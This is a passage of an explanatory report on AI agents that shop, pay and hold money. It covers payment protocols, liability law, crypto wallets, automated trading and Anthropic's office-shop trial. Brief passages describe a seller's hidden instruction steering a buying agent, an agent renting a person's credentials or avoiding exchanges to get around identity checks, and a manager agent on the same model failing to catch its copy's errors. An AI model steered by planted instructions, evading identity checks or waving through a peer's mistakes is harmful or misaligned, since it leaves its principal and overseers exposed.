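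Probably neither the customer's permission nor the site's should settle the matter alone. Goldman observes that if every site could set binding conditions for every visitor, people would run legal risks in ordinary browsing. But sites have to be able to repel attacks, and he expects them to claim more power than they need for that. A workable rule might let a customer's agent do what she could do herself, at roughly human pace, if it identifies itself. No court has gone that far, and the rule would be of little use to her if the shop could refuse every agent that identified itself.

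### Who becomes the gatekeeper

Sites currently favour people over agents, especially people with an established account and an ordinary browser. Among agents, they favour those of large operators, which can negotiate access. Muse, for example, can buy through connectors provided by its partners, which a small developer would struggle to get from a big shop. Amazon still refused Muse, although Zuckerberg said that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. An agent from an unknown maker that accurately identifies itself is in the worst position, because it gets no benefit from doing so.

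Amazon risks little by refusing, because few customers would leave over it. Reuters cites a Salesforce report that only 8% of American shoppers use agents for purchases. Amazon could still change its position. By late November it was discussing terms with Meta, according to a Fortune report summarised in Xataka's *Amazon está negociando con Meta abrirle la puerta a Muse*, and the main obstacles were search results and advertising. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he might admit outside agents for a good "exchange of value". If the two companies agree, customers may get an agent whose suggestions partly reflect the terms of that deal.

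Smaller sites often leave the decision to a supplier. Since 15 September 2026, domains new to Cloudflare have blocked agents and AI training bots on pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the setting, Engadget reports. Many owners will never look at the setting, and Cloudflare is so large that its default amounts to a policy for much of the web. Open standards don't prevent concentration, though Galilee and colleagues describe Cloudflare as a neutral layer built on them. Sites will mostly accept tokens that many visitors have, and visitors will get tokens that many sites accept, so a few issuers could end up vouching for nearly everyone.

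An agent acting for itself would have no account history and no operator to sign for it. It could get around this by renting a person's account or credential. The trade in World ID accounts suggests some people would be willing to sell.

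## How agents pay, and who is legally responsible

An agent that gets into a shop still has to pay for the pump, and most payment systems expect a person to do that.

### What an ordinary payment asks of the buyer

When the workshop owner confirms her card payment on her phone, she completes a step that EU rules generally require. Her bank has to check two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). Her approval is valid only for that shop and that amount. Banks may skip the check for some payments, including many of up to €30, but the pump costs €36.40 with delivery, so the agent has to wait for her approval unless another exemption applies.

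Card fees are another obstacle because part of each fee is usually fixed. If a payment company charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, the shop pays €1.36 on the pump, which it can afford. On a one-cent purchase, the fee would be about 30 times the price. Visa acknowledges that fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and that the web came to depend on advertising instead. People rarely need to make one-cent purchases, but an agent might want to buy a single database record or a short answer from another company's model.

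Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) lists five steps for using a paid API: opening an account, passing an identity check, buying credits or a subscription, looking after an API key, and paying. Banks have their own identity checks, known as KYC ("know your customer"), for which they ask for a name, an address, a date of birth and an official document. If the customer is a company, they also ask who owns or controls it. An agent cannot supply any of this about itself.

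The owner can get around most of these obstacles by going through the steps once, storing her card and letting the agent use her accounts. This works well with four pump shops, but badly if the agent needs one record each from hundreds of services she has never heard of.

### x402: a price, a signature and a delivery

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 for purchases of this kind. The name comes from the status code 402, "Payment Required". A status code is a number that a web server returns with its reply, such as 404 for "not found". The web's engineers reserved 402 in the 1990s but had no payment method to go with it.

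Suppose a database charges one cent to look up which pump fits a given dishwasher:

1. The agent asks for the record.
2. The server returns 402, with the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that holds a private key, signs a transfer of that amount to that address. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a company that checks it, submits the transfer to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) and pays the network fee.
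5. The server returns the record and a receipt.

In simplified form, the terms in step 2 might be:

```
{"scheme": "exact", "network": "Base", "asset": "USDC",
 "amount": "10000", "payTo": "0x4f...c2"}
```

USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to match the value of a currency, in this case the dollar. The amount is in millionths of a dollar, so 10,000 is one cent. Base is a blockchain that Coinbase built.

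An x402 payment takes two round trips and requires no sign-up, API key or contract, according to Polygon, another blockchain that carries these payments. The buyer needs only a wallet, and the facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare.

The buyer loses some protection in return. A card customer can ask her bank to reverse a payment, but if the database sends the wrong record after an x402 payment, a refund depends on the seller. The protocol doesn't set a total budget either, so the owner's simplest safeguard is to put only five dollars in the wallet.

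The fees are also low partly because someone else pays them. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that in August, network fees on Base equalled about a fifth of a typical 0.6-cent payment. Facilitators covered this cost, and only one payment processor charged for its service. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, reduces the cost differently. Dune explains that an agent authorises a spending limit once and then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each.

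### AP2: an order checked against signed limits

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, deals with permission. It moves no money itself, as the stablecoin company Eco points out, so the parties can use it with cards, bank transfers or stablecoins. It relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what a buyer has approved. For the pump, the process might go like this:

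1. The owner signs her limits: at most €40, at any of the four shops, for dishwasher parts. The first version of AP2 called this an Intent Mandate.
2. The agent chooses a pump, and the shop signs the final terms: one DP-40 at €36.40, including delivery.
3. The agent's software produces a Checkout Mandate for those terms. In UCP, a shopping protocol that can include AP2, this second signature also covers the shop's, so neither side can change the price unnoticed.
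4. A linked Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The companies involved check the signatures and limits before any money moves.
5. The owner and the shop get receipts, which they can use with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

The names in steps 3 and 4 come from the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. According to the login company Descope, the first version lets the card issuer see that an agent was involved and whether a person was present. If the owner is present, she can approve the exact basket instead of setting limits in advance.

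OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol connects chat assistants to shops' checkouts, so users can buy things within a conversation. Card networks are also adapting their systems. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* describes two Mastercard products: Agent Pay, which replaces the card number with a token and lets the bank and the shop see that the buyer has authorised the agent, and Verifiable Intent, which records what the buyer wanted. Visa (2026) announced in November that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and over 140 merchant-side companies had joined its programme. These participants were still testing purchases by agents, so the figures don't measure how many agents buy anything.

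### A valid signature on the wrong pump

As with Web Bot Auth, a valid signature shows only that someone with the right key approved the data. It can't prove that the purchase is what the principal wanted. Suppose the principal's mandate allows any dishwasher pump under €40, and the agent buys one that doesn't fit her dishwasher. Every signature is still valid, and the price is within the limit.

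The result is the same if a seller's hidden instruction steers the agent to a worse pump at €39.90. The owner could prevent both mistakes by naming the shop and the part number in the mandate, but then she would have to do most of the shopping herself. Giving an agent more discretion makes its principal's signature weaker evidence that the principal approved any particular purchase.

Who signs also matters. Glama's *AP2 Mandates*, third-party notes for developers, says the buyer's agent can issue the Intent Mandate itself. A mandate issued by the agent is poor evidence of what the buyer wanted. With x402, the agent normally signs every payment, and no person reviews it before the facilitator sends it on.

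### What the x402 counts include

Because x402 payments go through public blockchains, anyone can count them. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis found about 138.5 million on Base by the end of September 2026. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026) adds that 87% were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, and that the largest category of spending was AI model use.

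Three other counts estimate how much of this is real trade. The first is in Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. The second is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), an academic preprint by Ling, Zhou and colleagues. Visa paid for the third, which uses data from the firm Artemis.

| Source | Period and blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
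| FintecDaily, from Chainalysis | To September 2026, Base, Solana and others | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Hodge | From May 2025, published September 2026; Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026; Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, without identified test and sham payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

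These counts follow different rules, so the slight rise from Ling and colleagues' June figure for Base to Chainalysis's September figure does not measure growth over the summer. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, although its own totals give about 14 cents. A few large payments can raise an average far above what most buyers pay.

Agents' payments are hard to measure because the blockchain records only a signed transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks identical to any other USDC transfer signed in the same way. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion of such transfers on five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of that went through a single contract that moves coins between blockchains, so the total is almost useless for estimating how much agents buy.

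Ling and colleagues therefore traced where the money came from and where it went. They grouped wallets that had the same source of funds or whose addresses shared a pattern unlikely to occur by chance, and they sorted each payment on Base into one of three categories.

| Category | How the researchers recognised it | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
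| Internal | Payer and recipient were in the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.83% |
| Unattributed | The money reached a wallet outside the payer's group, or the payer was in no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In the internal category, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Because facilitators pay the network fees, such payments cost their senders almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the full count of 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees.

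Some internal payments may be genuine, because a company that manages wallets for many customers might produce a similar pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for independent trade on Base, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no known link to them, and the upper figure counts all payments that were not provably fictitious. Even the lower figure could be too high, because the analysis may have missed links between buyers and sellers.

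In early 2026, Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* used Artemis's data to report that the artificial share had fallen from around 90% to the 20% range. Artemis doesn't disclose its full method, so outsiders can't check why its figure is so much lower than the 85% that Ling and colleagues classify as fictitious or internal. The two figures cover different periods and probably use different definitions.

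Real trade may come from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for signs of an agent, such as small payments of varying amounts. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value passed this test, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Hodge concedes that the test would miss an agent that always buys from one service at a fixed price, so the true share could be higher.

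These figures exclude card purchases. Mastercard reported in its third-quarter results for 2026 that purchases through agents were growing every week, but its chief executive said the numbers were not yet significant.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from shops without leaving ChatGPT. Stripe announced at the launch that customers in the United States could already buy from Etsy sellers and would soon be able to buy from over a million Shopify merchants. Buyers confirmed the delivery details and paid in the chat, and the shops handled shipping and returns, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026).

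Very few shops took part in ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that on 3 March 2026, Shopify's president said only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. OpenAI removed the feature the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. In a statement quoted by The Keyword, OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. Forrester found that most merchants with apps inside ChatGPT send customers to their own websites to pay.

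The withdrawal is weak evidence against agent purchases in general, because a person still confirmed every order. The difficulty was mainly commercial, since a shop had to connect its stock and payments to another company's product, and few had done so after five months.

### Who has to honour the agent's order

Visa says that if an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't obvious whether the user, the company running the agent, the maker of the model or the merchant should be responsible. The law is clearer about whether the order binds the person or company the agent was acting for, and usually it does.

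In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. In a 2012 case about an automated flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held that the person or company using a computer system, not the system itself, makes the declaration. A model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 takes much the same approach.

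The workshop owner therefore probably has to pay for a pump that her agent ordered by mistake. The US act lets a person cancel some mistakes made when dealing with someone else's program, if that program gave no chance to correct them, but it doesn't give the same right to someone whose own program made the mistake. European consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, but this doesn't help the owner because she is buying for a business.

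Sellers are responsible for their programs too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Courts have more difficulty when a contract's validity depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price, after considering what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software. That approach works less well for a language-model agent, because no programmer decided in advance how it would respond to a particular offer.

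Even if the order binds the owner, she may be able to recover the money from someone else. Her bank may have to refund a payment she didn't authorise. But if the agent followed a hidden instruction and stayed within the limits she signed, the bank can argue that she did authorise it. US rules for consumers' bank transfers generally exclude refunds when the customer gave someone else access to the account. It is unsettled how that exception applies to an agent that a company runs.

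She could also sue the agent's maker, although its terms of service probably limit what she can recover. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for injury and damage, not for a working pump that doesn't fit. In California, since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

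### Software as an owner or a defendant

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, but no major legal system treats software as one. An AI agent therefore can't own property, become a bank's customer or pay damages. US agency law treats the program as a tool of the person using it, not as an "agent", because that term means a person who acts for another.

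Some American states have written this into law. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. It would also treat any assets associated with an AI system as belonging to the people or organisations responsible for it.

Supporters of legal personhood argue that an AI system with its own money or insurance could compensate its victims directly. Opponents reply that its makers could leave it with few assets and avoid compensating victims themselves. Refusing personhood keeps people and companies responsible, but it doesn't help a victim who can't find out who ran the agent.

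A program might be able to control money through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company's operating agreement could require it to follow a program's decisions, and that the company might continue to exist after its last human member leaves. The company would own the money and could be sued, while the program made the decisions. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept a company without members. A person would still have to set up the company, and a bank would normally ask who controls it.

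### Holding money without owning it

A crypto wallet separates control of money from ownership more sharply than a bank account does. A bank follows the instructions of a customer it has identified, while a blockchain only checks whether the signature matches the wallet's key. An agent that holds the key can therefore spend the money without being a customer of any institution.

Having a wallet doesn't make an agent the legal owner of the money in it. The United Kingdom's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that digital assets can be property even if they don't fit the traditional legal categories, but the owner has to be a legal person. If a workshop owner puts $50 in her agent's wallet, the $50 remains hers. If she forgets about it and the agent turns it into $500, the agent has no legal title to the money.

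But her title may be hard to enforce. A court can order a person to hand over a key, but if the only copy is on a server nobody can find, the order achieves little. The public record may not help either. Hodge notes that registering the owner of an agent's wallet is voluntary, that nobody verifies the entries, and that most participants don't register.

Companies issue stablecoins, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at a particular address. The US GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to do this when they receive a lawful order. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, so Circle could stop nearly all of these payments if it knew which addresses to block. An agent could switch to a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, but the value of its balance would fluctuate and few x402 sellers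 would accept that currency.

### Where the identity checks return

Identity checks apply again when someone turns the tokens into ordinary money. Exchanges in the United States and the European Union have to identify their customers, and a bank checks the identity of the person who receives the dollars or euros. In the EU, crypto companies also have to pass on information about the sender and recipient with each transfer. An agent can't pass these checks in its own name, so it would need a person or company to open the account, and that person or company could then keep the money.

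Some exchanges enforce the checks poorly, and people also trade tokens directly with each other, without any checks. An agent can avoid conversion by buying only from sellers who accept tokens, including some that rent out servers. x402 still offered a small choice of sellers in June 2026. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but these had only 811 payment recipients between them, and just 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

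## Money in markets that were automated before language models

Programs earned money on networks long before agents had wallets, and finance has the longest record of people competing with programs. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Most major markets are now almost entirely electronic. In currency markets, programs account for roughly 70–80% of trading for immediate delivery, according to a Bank for International Settlements estimate cited in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026).

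Most of these programs are not AI agents. A typical one applies fixed rules to a stream of prices and could not compare two warranties or order a drain pump. Many don't decide what to buy. For example, a pension fund's manager may choose the shares and have a program split the order into small pieces.

### A race for an out-of-date price

Prices on an exchange come from the offers that traders leave there. A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, for example to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. It earns the difference, called the spread. Latency arbitrage is a way to profit from such offers in the moment after they go out of date:

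1. A market maker in London offers a share at £10.01.
2. The price of something closely related jumps, such as a futures contract on the whole stock index. The share is now worth about £10.05.
3. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the old offer. Other firms' programs send orders to buy at £10.01.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, its sender gains 4p and the market maker loses 4p.
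5. The messages that arrive too late fail.

The winner knows no more than the losers. Even if every firm saw the jump at the same instant and had identical equipment, the exchange would still have to put one message first.

The related price may be far away. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) examined SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Whenever the matching futures contract changed price in Chicago, trading in SPY rose about thirtyfold, starting when the news reached the exchanges in New Jersey. Light takes about four thousandths of a second to travel between the two places. Trading firms paid for chains of microwave towers because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre.

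Firms can also pay to get information sooner. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that subscribers to American exchanges' direct feeds see a new price within tens of microseconds (millionths of a second). The combined public feed took about 1,128 microseconds in 2015–16 but has since become faster.

### What the London messages revealed

Researchers usually can't see these races, because public market data leave out the messages that failed. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete record for 43 trading days in autumn 2015, which contains 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies.

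The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, 25,000 to 50,000 times as long. A language model that takes several seconds to choose an action would be slower still. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed their order.

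Races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, but the average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth were unprofitable when measured one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth £60 million a year in total in the UK. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

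Six firms entered nearly all the races and accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They made about 80% of the successful trades against old offers but had posted only 42% of those offers, so on balance they took money from everyone else. Market makers protect themselves by widening their spreads, and investors pay the difference. This costs roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade, which is negligible for a household saving for retirement but adds up for a large fund.

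The contest for speed is wasteful for the trading firms too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to buy speed to avoid losing to the others, although all of them would save money if none did. The same survey also credits automated trading with narrower spreads overall, so investors lose a little money to fast programs that have helped make trading cheaper.

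### Paying for a place in the block

On a blockchain, a trader can pay to have a transaction processed ahead of others. Ethereum, where much crypto trading takes place, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and someone has to decide their order within the block. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) defines maximal extractable value (MEV) as the profit available from including, excluding or reordering transactions. The idea goes back to *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019), which described programs that outbid each other in transaction fees to get an earlier place.

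The most harmful of the common forms is the sandwich attack. Suppose an automated exchange holds a pool of 1,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) and $2 million, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A customer who pays $100,000 should receive 47.6 ether. A program detects her pending order and buys $100,000 of ether just before it goes through. This raises the price, so she receives only 43.3 ether. The program then sells the ether it bought for about $109,500, a profit of $9,500 before fees. The customer can protect herself by setting a limit on the price she will accept.

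Much more of the trading is arbitrage between ordinary crypto exchanges and these pools. Prices on the ordinary exchanges move continuously, while a pool's price can change only when a new block arrives. Traders known as searchers buy from a pool when its price is too low and sell on the other exchange. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* that 19 searchers took $233.8 million this way in 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $32 per trade. Three of them took roughly three-quarters of that. The total is an estimate because only the pool's half of each trade is public.

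The searchers don't keep all the money they extract, because they pay the companies that assemble the blocks to include their trades first. Wu and colleagues found that searchers tied to a single block builder passed on most of what they extracted, and some lost money after these payments.

Ladóczki and colleagues consider arbitrage the only benign common type of MEV, because it keeps a pool's price in line with the wider market. In one large pool in September 2025, sandwich attacks brought in about $414 of the roughly $2,030 in daily MEV. But people who deposit money in a pool may not consider arbitrage benign, because they bear the loss when the pool sells to searchers too cheaply.

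### Arbitrage on prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade shares in the outcome of an event. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose an election has three candidates, whose Yes shares cost 45, 30 and 21 cents. One of them must win, so a trader who buys one of each for 96 cents will receive $1. However, she can't use the 96 cents while she waits for the result.

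If the three No shares cost $1.97 together, she can profit sooner. Two of the three candidates must lose, so the set is worth $2, and Polymarket lets traders exchange it for $2 immediately. She can then use the money again.

Two estimates of the total profit for the year to April 2025 differ by a factor of more than 100. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) puts it at $39.6 million, while *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) puts it at $291,424. In the first paper's data, the most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and some of the biggest traders bid so often that they looked like programs.

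The gap comes mainly from what each team counted. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases up to about an hour apart, so their total may include ordinary bets that happened to balance. Gebele and colleagues counted an immediate exchange only if the trader had acquired the shares in the previous ten seconds or so. They counted a set held until the result only if the trader completed it within ten minutes, and they left out trades between the Yes and No shares of a single outcome. Their total was $1.12 million over all their data, which run into early 2026. The median profit per exchange fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to 8 cents, as expected if more traders were competing for the same price gaps.

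Traders are sometimes limited by their money or by the supply of shares rather than by their speed. Of 624 price gaps that Gebele and colleagues observed in spring 2026, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, long enough for anyone to act by hand. To profit from most of the gaps they found, a trader has to tie up money until the result is known. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) found that few shares are on offer at the wrong price in basketball markets, which limits how much a trader can buy.

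Programs also make money on prediction markets in other ways. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino from April 2026, reports that accounts classed as bots had gained $131 million on Polymarket since the start of 2025, while all other accounts together had lost the same amount. Bots made up 5% of accounts and 75% of trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Most of the bots lost money, but 823 accounts made more than $100,000 each.

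The other accounts picked the right outcome more often than the bots, but they bought late and at worse prices. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, likewise found that successful traders post offers and wait for others to accept them, much as market makers do on a stock exchange.

"Bot" is a loose label here because it covers any account that averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total. Over 16 months, 1,000 trades is about two a day, which a keen person could easily manage. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that the median account in a sample drawn from busy markets made 46 trades in six weeks, or about one a day.

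Data from Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, have the same limitation. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted accounts in Kalshi's election markets by number of trades. The last column shows profit after fees as a share of the money traded.

| Trades per account | Share of users | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
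| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Some accounts in the bottom row may belong to people who watch the market all day. The others are probably conventional trading programs rather than language models, since the language models that traded on Kalshi in early 2026 lost 22.6% on average, according to *Prediction Arena* (2026).

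### What people stopped doing

By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose programs rapidly place and cancel orders, had taken over market making on most exchanges. Traders who quoted prices on exchange floors for a living could not compete. The firms still need people to design the programs, choose which markets to enter and raise money. Aquilina and colleagues consider skilled staff perhaps the most important part of the race to trade faster, ahead of microwave links.

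Slower investing also remained open to people. Someone who buys a share to keep for ten years has little reason to care about a delay of ten microseconds. In *The Robots Make the Predictions* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine writes that investors' gains come from economic growth and from other people's losses. A shareholder gets part of the growth, so she can do well even if faster traders take a little from her. A prediction market has no growth to share, so fast traders' gains come from slow traders' losses.

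People also kept the power to make rules. Aquilina and colleagues could study the London races only because Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to demand the messages from the exchange.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. In a joint report, US regulators put much of the blame on a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a fund manager. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

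Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The futures price began to recover after the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Economists still disagree about how much the one program mattered. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, eventually pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market.

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on 1 August 2012 had a simpler cause. The firm had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old function, which kept sending orders to the market for trades that Knight had already completed. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then began to do the same.

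Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. The firm survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Staff were in the building and had the authority to stop the program, but they took most of an hour to find out what it was doing.

### Halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

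Trading halts give people time to see what is happening. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Since 2013 they have also paused trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. But nobody can sell during a halt, so investors who expect one may rush to sell before it begins.

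IEX, an American stock exchange, has a "speed bump" of about 61 km of coiled fibre, which delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. During the delay, the exchange can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader reaches them. No person could make a decision in that time, but an investor with one of these orders benefits without doing anything.

In 2015, Budish and fellow economists Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to end the races. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would gain from its speed only if news arrived in the 10 microseconds when it could still get an order into the auction and they could not. With ten auctions a second, that would happen with one piece of news in 10,000. Otherwise,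 the firms would have to compete on price. If several of them wanted the share in the earlier example, they would bid it up from £10.01 towards £10.05, and the market maker would lose little or nothing.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They point out that the firms profiting from it have good reason to defend the present system. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long held auctions every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in 2020.

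The single price is essential to the proposal. Ethereum also collects transactions in batches, but it carries them out one after another at changing prices. Its traders still compete to be first, and have moved much of their spending from faster connections to payments for a better position in the batch.

### Fast programs and their owners

Evidence from finance strongly supports the claim that programs beat people where the task is fixed, the signal is public and the connection is direct. Under those conditions, people stopped competing. But the money at stake, $5 billion a year, was small compared with the wealth in the same markets. It is about 0.005% of the value of the world's listed companies, which are worth more than $100 trillion. Trading firms earn much more from market making and other strategies, but they have not come to own the companies whose shares they trade.

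The gains are also concentrated among a few firms. When a program wins £2 in a London race, the money belongs to the company that runs it. Knight's shareholders likewise bore the loss when its software failed. The trading records are evidence that automation can move money from people who trade more slowly to the owners of fast programs, which could greatly increase inequality.

Automated markets are weaker evidence about what an AI agent might do with money under its control. A trading program can use its profits only to make more trades, unless a programmer has written a function for renting a server or hiring someone. A general-purpose agent with a wallet might do both. Decades of automated trading can't show whether it would, because trading programs couldn't choose how to spend their profits.

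## Money earned by language-model agents

Since 2025, several companies have given general-purpose agents money, tools and time to see whether the agents could make more. Reports of these trials use the word "earned" for four different amounts:

- gross income: everything that customers pay
- profit: what is left after stock, rent, wages, fees and the tokens the agent uses
- profit above a baseline: how much more the agent made than a simple alternative, such as leaving the money in the bank
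- money under the agent's control: whatever it can spend without asking anyone.

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it sells €50,000 worth of pumps below cost, it has a high gross income but no profit. If it gains 5% on shares while the market gains 10%, it makes a profit but does worse than the baseline. An agent with $100,000 in its account controls a lot of money even while losing it.

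### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves, and the company also played the wholesaler.

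Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Press accounts put the loss at about a fifth of its $1,000 starting balance over roughly a month. The largest single loss came from tungsten cubes, which staff had begun to order as a joke and Claudius priced without looking up their cost. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

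The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a switch to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, along with better tools and more machines, including some in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic.

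Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model. The case is an example of how poorly identical copies catch each other's errors.

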